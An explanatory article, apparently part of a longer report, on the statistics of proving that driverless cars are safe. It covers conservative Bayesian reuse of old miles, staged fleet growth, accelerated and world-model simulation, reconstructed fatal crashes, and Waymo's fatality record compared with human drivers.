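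### A fix that may have failed

A recent Waymo recall shows why a software change can't be assumed to help. The company's taxis had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said that it had finished deploying corrective software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. The agency said that most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents that draws on press reports.

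An open query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo was also driving far more by then, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had lowered the rate per mile. But if the reports are accurate, the fix did not remove the fault. This is evidence against growth models that assume every fix works. It is weaker evidence against the belief that a new release is no worse than the old one, because that could be true even if the fix achieved nothing.

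Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A record of crashes, pooled or not, would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

### A version thought to be better

An assessor can also give the old miles partial credit, depending on how likely it is that the change did no harm. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how to do this with conservative Bayesian inference. They considered software that responds to separate demands, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and assumed that the old and new versions do the same job in the same conditions. The assessor states two beliefs:

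- With confidence a, the old version's probability of failure is no higher than p.
- With confidence c, the new version is no worse than the old one.

Both beliefs are true with a probability of at least a + c − 1. In the worst case, the new version fails on every demand whenever either belief is false. Before any testing, its expected probability of failure could therefore be as high as:

1 − (a + c − 1) × (1 − p)

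If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the worst-case probability that the new version fails on a given demand is 0.11, or about one in nine. This drops to 0.005 after ten demands without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, however long the test, because the assessor's beliefs are consistent with the old version failing exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one being exactly as good.

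The same reasoning applies to deaths per mile. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that the old release was at least twice as safe as human drivers. Then a + c − 1 is the assessor's prior confidence that the new release is also at least twice as safe. Putting that prior confidence into the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference gives the number of miles the new release must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is no more dangerous than human drivers.

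| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Prior confidence that it is twice as safe as human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 548 million |
| 80% | 79% | 297 million |
| 90% | 89% | 157 million |
| 95% | 94% | 35 million |
| 96% | 95% | 0 |

The old record reduces the test miles a new release needs only if the assessor is very sure about the change. At 80 percent confidence, the new release needs more than the 275 million miles of the ordinary test. At 90 percent it needs 157 million, and at 96 percent it needs none, so a small error in this judgement could let a dangerous release skip its road test. Justifying the belief about the old release with an ordinary confidence bound would also take 845 million miles without a death.

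Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on the belief that a new version was no worse. They suggest looking at how often similar changes have made software less reliable. Without such data, they think 50 percent would be a cautious figure for the chance that a bug fix leaves the software no worse, since programmers improve software more often than they harm it. At 50 percent, however, the new release would need about twice as many miles as in the ordinary test.

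They also warn against using the probability distribution for the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one. This shortcut looks cautious but is too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old version fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the new one then passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut gives an expected failure probability of 0.000009, but the worst case is 0.000026, almost three times as high. The shortcut leaves out the possibility that the change turned a very poor version into a mediocre one, which could pass a long test that the very poor version would soon fail.

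### Moving to a new city

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. The assessor then needs confidence that the new surroundings are no more dangerous for the vehicle than the old ones.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, applied this to a vehicle moving from one city to another. They rounded the human death rate to one per 100 million miles and assumed 90 percent confidence, in each city, that the vehicle's death rate was one hundredth of that. The table uses their formula and assumes 95 percent confidence that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. It gives how many miles the vehicle must drive in the new city to show, also with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

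| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles needed without a death in the new city |
|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 76 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A few hundred million miles in the old city replace most of the test miles needed in the new one. But beyond 460 million miles, a longer record in the old city makes the new test longer. This happens because the assessor has allowed a 5 percent chance that the new city is more dangerous, but has not specified how that chance depends on the vehicle's safety in the old city. In the worst case, the new city is more dangerous exactly when the vehicle is extremely safe in the old one, so strong evidence of safety in the old city becomes evidence of danger in the new one. If the assessor were only 80 percent confident that the new city was no more dangerous,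 the old record would not shorten the test at all.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed this odd result by requiring a stronger belief from the assessor, who must be equally confident that the change does no harm *however safe the old version was*. This suits a change such as adding an independent safety monitor, which should prevent some accidents whatever the rest of the system does. More miles on the old version then always raise confidence in the new version, but never above the assessor's confidence in the change. If that is 95 percent, a long enough record on the old version could replace the new road test. If it is 93 percent, the new version would still need 36 million miles under the table's assumptions, however long the old version's clean record.

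Many updates do not qualify. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer.

### Seasons, motorways and snow

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much winter driving should count towards a claim about summer driving in the same city with the same software. In its example, 14 percent of winter situations are hazardous, compared with 9 percent in summer, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure could replace about 120 summer situations without one, and further winter driving added progressively less.

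This was an easy case, because the vehicle moved from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city faces harder conditions. Waymo says the cities in its published comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. An assessor would need other evidence, such as tests on snowy roads, before counting any of the old miles there.

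Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. They may well be safer for its cars than city streets, but they are also safer for human drivers. A fleet that killed 0.6 people per 100 million miles everywhere would have about half the human death rate on urban arterials, but would be no better than human drivers on urban interstates. Showing that a new kind of road is no more dangerous for the vehicle therefore does not show that the vehicle is safer than human drivers there.

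Insurers face the same question about new cities, because they have to set a price before an operator has driven there. Jang studied 648 crashes of Waymo vehicles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, most of them far less serious than a fatal crash, and used a standard actuarial formula to blend each city's own crash rate with the average for all four. The city's own rate had a weight of 0.46 in Phoenix, which had the most miles, and 0.12 in Austin, which had the fewest. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles and the four-city average was 5.6, so the blended estimate for Phoenix was 4.4.

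Crash rates clearly differed between cities. When Jang hid one city and predicted its crashes from the other three, models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than one that assumed a single rate. Knowing which cities had similar streets and traffic did not measurably improve the predictions, but Jang's simulations suggest that detecting a real improvement would take about 12 cities.

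Jang's method is more useful than its forecasts for cities where Waymo had no record in the data. Those forecasts were very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for Miami of 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were between 0.7 and 1.2, well below the rate in any of the four existing cities, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in most of the crashes. That effect multiplies the crash rate by about six in Jang's model.

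Jang also treats each software release as a new risk, but the data do not show how many miles each version drove, so a version with many crashes may just have done most of the driving. Jang estimates each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's earlier driving. Because Waymo was expanding quickly in Austin, this probably undercounts the miles driven there and makes the city look too dangerous.

A first million miles in a new city would still give an insurer some evidence about crashes, though almost none about deaths. If Waymo had no crashes over that distance in Miami, Jang's middle estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.30 per million miles, and if it had three, the estimate would rise to 2.13.

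### Releasing in stages

All these methods test whether a vehicle's death rate is low enough. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, address the easier question of how far the fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call that distance the "confidence horizon". Their gradual release works because each stretch without an accident increases that distance.

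*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had completed more than 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only 1,000. Those tests cannot justify confidence in the type over its whole lifetime, but together with other evidence they may justify confidence in the first few aircraft for six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

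Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a fleet will practically never kill anyone, but has no idea how dangerous it would be otherwise. Before the fleet has driven, the worst-case risk of a death is 10 percent, even over a short distance. If it then drives n miles without a death, the worst-case risk is 2.6 percent over the next n miles and 4.9 percent over the next 3n miles. A regulator willing to accept a 5 percent risk at each stage could therefore let the fleet quadruple its total mileage each time. Starting from one million miles without a death, the fleet would pass 250 million after four more stages if it continued to kill no one.

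The horizon is a distance, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 100 cars would take about 200 days to drive 12 million miles, and 1,000 cars would take about 20. Bishop and colleagues therefore adjust the fleet's growth to keep the risk within the limit.

The first stage is the hardest to justify because all the evidence predates driverless operation. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) suggests adding a weaker claim that the assessor expects to hold even if the main one is wrong. For example, tests with a human driver might show that the fleet is at worst ten times as deadly as human drivers. The risk of a death in the first million miles would then be about 1 percent instead of 10 percent. The weaker claim helps most at the beginning and makes little difference after a long safe record.

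Early passengers and other people on the road still bear more risk than later ones. After one million miles without a death, the worst-case expected death rate in the original example is 3.9 per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate. It falls below the human rate after about 3.6 million such miles. A small fleet exposes fewer people to this risk but does not make each mile safer for them. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers have no choice about taking part.

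The calculation assumes that the vehicle's accident rate stays the same from one stage to the next. If a software update arrives between stages, the developer needs either a new small-scale trial or a convincing argument that the update did no harm.

### What regulators accept instead

Regulators in other industries have long had to approve systems that they could not test for long enough. Bishop and colleagues describe two solutions:

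- Western aviation regulators set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but do not ask for statistical proof that software meets it. They require evidence that the developer followed good engineering practices.
- Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development as well as independent checks, which include statistical testing. It usually applies this to systems with less extreme targets, since a reactor has several layers of protection.

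Rules about changes often rely on comparison with an existing system. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody had worked out mathematically what such claims imply. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is stricter and accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this rule wastes relevant experience.

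The main alternative to a mileage proof for autonomous vehicles is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, developers update the safety case as they learn from operation. Waymo prepares its own safety case and arranges an independent analysis of it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates that include one for updates, in which the developer has to show that the planned changes are adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly. They also ask reviewers to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. The failure of an earlier fix would be one example.

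US regulators also depend on crash reports, which NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles even when the damage is minor. NHTSA can investigate if it suspects a problem. These reports, like those California now collects, can reveal a bad software release without waiting for 275 million miles, but only after it has reached public roads.

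## What simulated miles can and cannot replace

Simulation can test a release before it reaches public roads, without endangering anyone. The driving software runs as usual, but a computer supplies the streets and traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes an idea then current in the industry, to drive the software for tens of billions of virtual miles and so reach the distance a statistical claim requires. Waymo (2026) reports that by February 2026 its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation.

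If a simulator produces each traffic situation as often as it occurs on real roads, a simulated mile provides as much evidence as a real one. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent still takes 8.8 billion miles, so plain simulation saves a lot of time and money but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. Running in real time at 25 miles per hour, 40,000 copies of a simulator would cover 8.8 billion miles in a year, and the 275 million miles of RAND's zero-death test in 12 days. If the simulator matched real roads perfectly, a developer could repeat that test for every release.

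### Making dangerous situations more common

Nearly all of those simulated miles would be uneventful. Importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events, reduces the computing time used on them. The analyst first works out how often each situation occurs in ordinary traffic. The simulator then generates the dangerous situations much more often, and the analyst weights each crash by the situation's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation. A crash in a situation that the simulator made 1,000 times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

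If p(x) is the natural frequency of situation x, q(x) is its frequency in the simulation, and c(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n simulated situations is:

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose one in 10,000 cars that cut in front of an autonomous vehicle does so dangerously close, and the vehicle crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. It then crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins on average, so a plain simulation would need about 10 million cut-ins to produce 100 crashes.

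The simulator can instead make half of all cut-ins dangerously close. Each close cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Simulating 2,000 cut-ins will produce about 1,000 close ones and 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is again one in 100,000. It is about as precise as the plain simulation's estimate but requires one five-thousandth as many simulated cut-ins.

The method can fail badly if the analyst is wrong about which situations are dangerous. Suppose the vehicle also fails to detect a certain kind of low trailer, which appears in one of every 50,000 cut-ins at an ordinary distance, and always hits it. The true crash probability is then three times as high. But 2,000 simulated cut-ins include only about 1,000 at an ordinary distance, so there is a 98 percent chance that none involves the trailer. In that case the estimate will be a third of the true value,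 and the analyst will see no sign of the error in the results. If one cut-in does involve the trailer, that crash has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to more than 30 times the true value.

These errors average out over many repetitions, as long as the simulator can generate every possible crash. If it never generates the trailer, the estimate stays too low however long the simulation runs.

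### Accelerated tests

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied importance sampling to simulations of cars cutting in. They started with 403,581 lane changes from a study of everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used those in which the gap was closing to model how close and how fast people cut in. The vehicle under test was a simple computer model with cruise control and an approximation of the emergency braking in a 2011 Volvo. To choose how often to sample each kind of lane change, they ran simulations in batches and shifted each new batch towards the kinds that had caused crashes in the previous one.

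The plain and accelerated simulations ran until each estimate was within 20 percent at 80 percent confidence. A conflict in the table means the automated vehicle entered a zone close beside or behind the car that cut in.

| Event | Miles in plain simulation | Miles in accelerated simulation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,800 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
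| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, it reduced the number of lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest came from leaving out the driving between lane changes, which averaged 7.6 miles. Leaving it out is reasonable when studying crashes that involve a car cutting in, but the test then covers no other kind of crash.

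Whole journeys are harder to accelerate. Every nearby vehicle makes many choices a second, and a journey's weight is the product of the weights of all those choices. If the simulator alters many of them, the weights vary so wildly that a few journeys dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by letting the surrounding vehicles drive normally nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them performs a dangerous manoeuvre. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding more than 99 percent of the simulated time steps.

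The tests used modelled vehicles in simulation and then a real Lincoln MKZ on two tracks in Michigan. The Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and responded to virtual traffic. The table gives the number of test drives needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Test | Plain | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
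| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The researchers also ran about 234 million plain simulations of the 400-metre drives as a check. The accelerated traffic caused crashes 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, the crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact all agreed with the plain results. This is strong evidence that the sampling was correct, but not that the simulated traffic was realistic, since both sets of results came from the same simulator.

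The track results deserve more caution because they come from only 156 drives. A fault that the virtual traffic exposed in only one drive in 500 would have a 73 percent chance of not appearing in any of them, and the stated margin of error reflects only the crashes that did appear. Feng and colleagues also found that the test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate when they trained the network on traffic it was generating itself, even though crashes became more frequent during training, as intended. They solved the problem by collecting the training data from traffic with fixed behaviour.

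*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) offers some protection against such errors by estimating an upper bound on the crash probability instead of the probability itself. It trains a neural network to mark out a region that should contain all the dangerous situations, though it may also include safe ones. Training mistakes then loosen the bound without making it falsely low.

All these tests measured crashes of any severity, which are far more common than deaths. Zhao, Lam and colleagues estimated injuries by applying a formula for injury risk to the speed of each simulated impact. A similar formula could convert crashes into estimated deaths, but it would add error, because survival also depends on the victim's age and health.

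Showing that a system is dangerous takes much less testing than showing that it is safe. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware's planning software, which crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as human drivers. The researchers gave the planner perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights, so perception errors caused none of the crashes.

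### Simulators that learn from video

The newest simulators are learned world models, neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record next. The Waymo World Model is adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. It generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the weather, or rerun a recorded drive with the car taking a different action. They can also simulate events that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

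These scenes can show whether the software handles an elephant, but not how much elephants add to its death rate. Estimating that requires p(x), the frequency of the event on real roads, which the model does not provide. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about scenario-based testing, in which developers work through a list of difficult situations. Even if the list covers every category of danger and the software passes, developers can't tell how much risk remains unless they also know how often each situation occurs. They may also find and fix many faults that would rarely have mattered.

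A world model can also be wrong about what happens next. Companies and researchers mostly record ordinary driving, which almost never ends in a crash, so a model trained on these recordings will tend to generate safe endings. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured this tendency in two leading models, Vista and GEM. Each model received one image from each of 100 real dashcam videos, taken half a second before a collision, and the path that the car then followed. Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of cases and GEM in 12 percent. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the car left its given path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. The other vehicle sometimes vanished.

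The researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, and it generated the collision in 86 percent of cases. They also tested it on recordings from a real van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, compared with 30 percent of them for Vista. *ReSim* (2025) addresses the same shortage of unsafe driving examples by adding dangerous manoeuvres from a conventional simulator to the training data. The resulting model may inherit errors in that simulator's physics or traffic.

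The Wisconsin model is a clear improvement for choosing between braking and driving on, but it cannot yet be used to measure a crash rate. It generated false collisions in 8 percent of 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection and in no more than 1 percent of 100 clips from a standard driving dataset. If a clip lasts two seconds, a car at 25 miles per hour passes through 72 of them in a mile, so even a 1 percent rate would add about 0.7 false crashes per mile. Human drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles. A test on 100 clips is also far too small to show that the false collision rate is low enough.

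### Waymo in reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city near Phoenix where Waymo operated. They excluded crashes with missing records and crashes that did not suit the simulation, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, leaving 72.

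Researchers used police records to reconstruct how each vehicle had moved in a set of crashes, then ran 91 simulations, each replacing one human driver with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected action led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react.

| Role of Waymo's software | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
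|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator (52) | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder (39) | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The software avoided the initiators' crashes by driving normally, such as by stopping at red lights and staying in its lane, and never needed an emergency manoeuvre. Driving this way is a real advantage, because people die when drivers run red lights, but these crashes are not a hard test of a system designed to obey traffic laws.

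The responder's role was harder. In all four of the less severe crashes, another driver turned left across the car's path. The smallest relative drop in the estimated risk of serious injury was from 48 to 37 percent, and the largest was from 11 to 0.7 percent. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The 82 percent figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 39 cases. If these were a random sample of such crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 67 to 91 percent.

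Scanlon and colleagues give several reasons the results might differ on a real road. Police records leave speeds and positions uncertain, and the software avoided some crashes by small margins. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, but a real failure might happen when sensors perform unusually badly.

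Even perfect reconstructions of human crashes would cover only situations in which people failed. An autonomous vehicle may fail in situations that people handle without difficulty, and a collection of human crashes leaves these out. The school-bus violations that led to Waymo's recall were a fault of this kind, although they caused no reported collisions. Scanlon and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle might also create new dangers by confusing other drivers.

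Suppose a fleet avoided 90 percent of the fatal crashes that human drivers have, leaving 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. If new kinds of failure killed one person per 100 million miles, the fleet's total would be 1.11, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. No number of reconstructed human crashes could reveal these failures. Waymo therefore combines crash reconstruction with other methods, including analysis of possible faults and simulated driving over billions of miles.

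### The error that more simulation cannot reduce

An estimate from simulation can be wrong because the simulation covered too few miles or because the simulator was unrealistic. More simulated miles reduce the first error, called sampling error, but not the second.

A fleet with a true rate of 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate, would look safer than human drivers in a simulator that reproduced only half of its deaths. After 10 billion simulated miles, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles. After 100 billion, it would run from about 0.75 to 0.86. The additional miles would narrow the interval around the wrong rate, and importance sampling would do the same with fewer simulated miles.

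Small errors in modelling ordinary behaviour can cause large errors in crash rates, because crashes arise from extreme behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of how drivers' actions vary. A Gaussian distribution consistently produced too few crashes, while a distribution that made extreme actions more common matched real crash rates for both human drivers and autonomous vehicles. A value five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws from a Gaussian distribution, but another distribution with the same average and standard deviation can produce it a thousand times as often.

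A simulator can also leave out a danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers a developer who records 100 million miles of driving and uses them to simulate 10 billion. Many hazards that occur once every 100 million miles, or less often, will be missing from the recordings.

Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each of which a car meets once in a billion miles on average. About 95 of them will appear in the recordings. The developer can improve the software until it handles all 95 and the simulation runs without a failure. On the road, a car will still meet one of the other 905 every 1.1 million miles on average. If one in 100 of those encounters killed someone, they would cause 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is most of the human death rate.

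Learned world models can generate hazards that are not in the recordings, but only if someone thinks of them or the model produces them unprompted. Cars can also fail on hazards the developer already knows about. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column about world models and roadworks, describes two Waymo recalls. In May 2026 the company recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road, although it had included a flooded street in the scenes it used to introduce its world model in February. In June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed motorway work zones and keep driving at speed.

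The column does not blame the world model, since a car may recognise a hazard and still prioritise avoiding a different one. It argues that a car can fail in a situation the developer has already simulated when speed, traffic and temporary signs combine in a new way. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) likewise reports that the cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands.

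Checking a simulator's death rate against real roads requires the same data that simulation was supposed to replace. Suppose a simulator gives a fleet half the human death rate, and an assessor wants to rule out a true rate twice as high, which would equal the human rate. The assessor would need at least 275 million real miles without a death to show that the fleet's rate is below the human one. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) argues that validating the simulator is even harder than validating the vehicle, because no virtual world can reproduce every detail and interaction. Newer simulators have weakened this argument, but it still applies. Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous method for converting a simulator's realism into a measurable risk.

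### Checking simulators on commoner events

Developers can check a simulator against events that are common enough to measure on real roads, such as reported crashes. If a fleet crashes about as often as human drivers do, estimating its rate of reported crashes to within 20 percent takes 51 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has driven far more than that. If the simulator correctly predicts the number, locations and speeds of these crashes, its predictions about deaths become more credible.

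*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports such a check on CrashSim, a program that generates crashes for testing autonomous vehicles. CrashSim's proportions of sixteen crash types closely matched those in real data, while those of two earlier programs differed substantially for several types. This supports CrashSim as a source of realistic human crashes, but it does not show how often an autonomous vehicle would crash or whether its crashes would be the same types.

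Real driving can also correct a simulator directly. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses scenes that a car has both driven in reality and repeated in simulation, along with many more scenes that exist only in simulation. Its estimate is:

real average + b × (simulated average in the extra scenes − simulated average in the paired scenes)

The factor b depends on how closely the simulated results track the real ones. A constant simulator error cancels because it appears in both simulated averages. In one estimate of how close cars came to other vehicles at junctions, 138 real scenes and 781 extra simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real scenes would have alone.

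This nearly sixfold saving applies only to events that occur in the real scenes. If nobody dies in them, the real average is zero and b cannot be calculated. Extending any of these checks to deaths requires assuming that common and deadly events are related, as does extrapolating from near misses on real roads. There are about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a simulator could be right about 99 percent of crashes and wrong about all the fatal ones.

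Simulation can shorten a road test by raising the assessor's prior confidence, even if it cannot replace the test. If an assessor gives a fleet an even chance of meeting the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, conservative Bayesian inference without simulation requires 273 million road miles without a death. Now suppose the fleet first completes an unlimited number of simulated miles without a death. A good simulator would have exposed a fleet that missed the goal, but a bad one would show no deaths for any fleet. If v is the assessor's initial confidence that the simulator is good, and v does not depend on how safe the fleet is, confidence that the fleet meets the goal rises from 1/2 to 1 / (2 − v).

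| Confidence that the simulator is good | Confidence in the fleet after simulation | Road miles still needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 273 million |
| 50% | 67% | 209 million |
| 80% | 83% | 124 million |
| 90% | 91% | 59 million |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |

Simulation could therefore replace more than half of the road test for an assessor who is 80 percent sure that the simulator is accurate. Further simulated miles would not raise that confidence, because an inaccurate simulator would produce the same clean record. Only comparisons with real driving can raise it, and for now these must rely mainly on events much less serious than deaths.

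## What the record of deaths in driverless fleets shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026 the project, now called Waymo, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, about 200 times as far. Human drivers kill about three people over that distance, so the deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars are now worth testing against the Poisson model.

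### How far the fleets have driven

Waymo publishes its mileage for five areas: 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, not motorways.

Most of these miles are recent. In Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market, the yearly total rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of the company's crash reports, gives the fleet's total as 127 million miles in September 2025 and 170 million in December. The fleet therefore drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 50 million a quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada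 trimestre* (2026) still reported that pace in late October. If that pace has continued, the total is now around 350 million.

Waymo passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July 2026, with thousands of cars that each drive much less than RAND assumed.

The published total leaves out Waymo's driving in its newer cities, which are not yet among the five areas. The company was serving 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

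Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires them to report it. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. If there were no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, but outsiders cannot check the number of deaths. The Chinese government releases no crash data, and a researcher quoted by Understanding AI says that censors remove posts about autonomous vehicle crashes.

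In April 2026, however, Apollo Go had the kind of shared failure that the Poisson model leaves out. Its taxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on motorways, when the service appeared to shut down. Several crashes seem to have followed.

### Three fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Since then, three people have died in known crashes involving a driverless Waymo, which was empty each time.

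The first crash happened in San Francisco on a Sunday night in January 2025. A Waymo was stopped in traffic at a red light when a vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo told NBC Bay Area that another vehicle, travelling at extreme speed, had just hit the one that struck its car. One person died and seven were injured. It was the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's published mileage covers the place, date and type of road.

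The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, at 1:21 in the morning on 14 September 2025. Waymo's federal crash report, *Report 30270-11713*, describes the car slowing for a right turn into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit the car's rear left corner from behind, and the rider fell into the next lane. A passing car then ran over the rider and drove away. The report lists the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour. This crash also falls within the published mileage.

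The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. The fullest account is *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). A man stepped into the road and an SUV hit him at about 35 miles per hour, throwing him some 30 feet into the opposite lane. A Waymo approaching in that lane had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour, and he struck its left rear side. He died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

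The Dallas crash was on an ordinary street, but it falls outside the published record because Dallas is not one of the five areas covered and the mileage stops in June, before the crash. The record therefore contains two known fatal crashes, with one death in each.

Waymo's injury figures provide a check on that count. The company does not report fatal crashes separately but includes them among serious-injury-or-worse crashes. Its published rates and percentages imply three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, two around San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If these include the two known fatal crashes, at most one more was fatal. The check is imperfect because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time.

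### Testing the record against human drivers

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, a third below the national death rate. But the exact Poisson upper bound for two deaths is 6.30 expected deaths, or 2.3 per 100 million miles over this distance, which is about twice the national rate. With no deaths, the upper bound would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles.

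The record is far from proof by RAND's standard. It looks better when compared with the matching human rate, which counts vehicles in fatal crashes. The table gives the chance that human drivers would have a record at least as good as Waymo's. Waymo passes the test if that chance is 5 percent or less.

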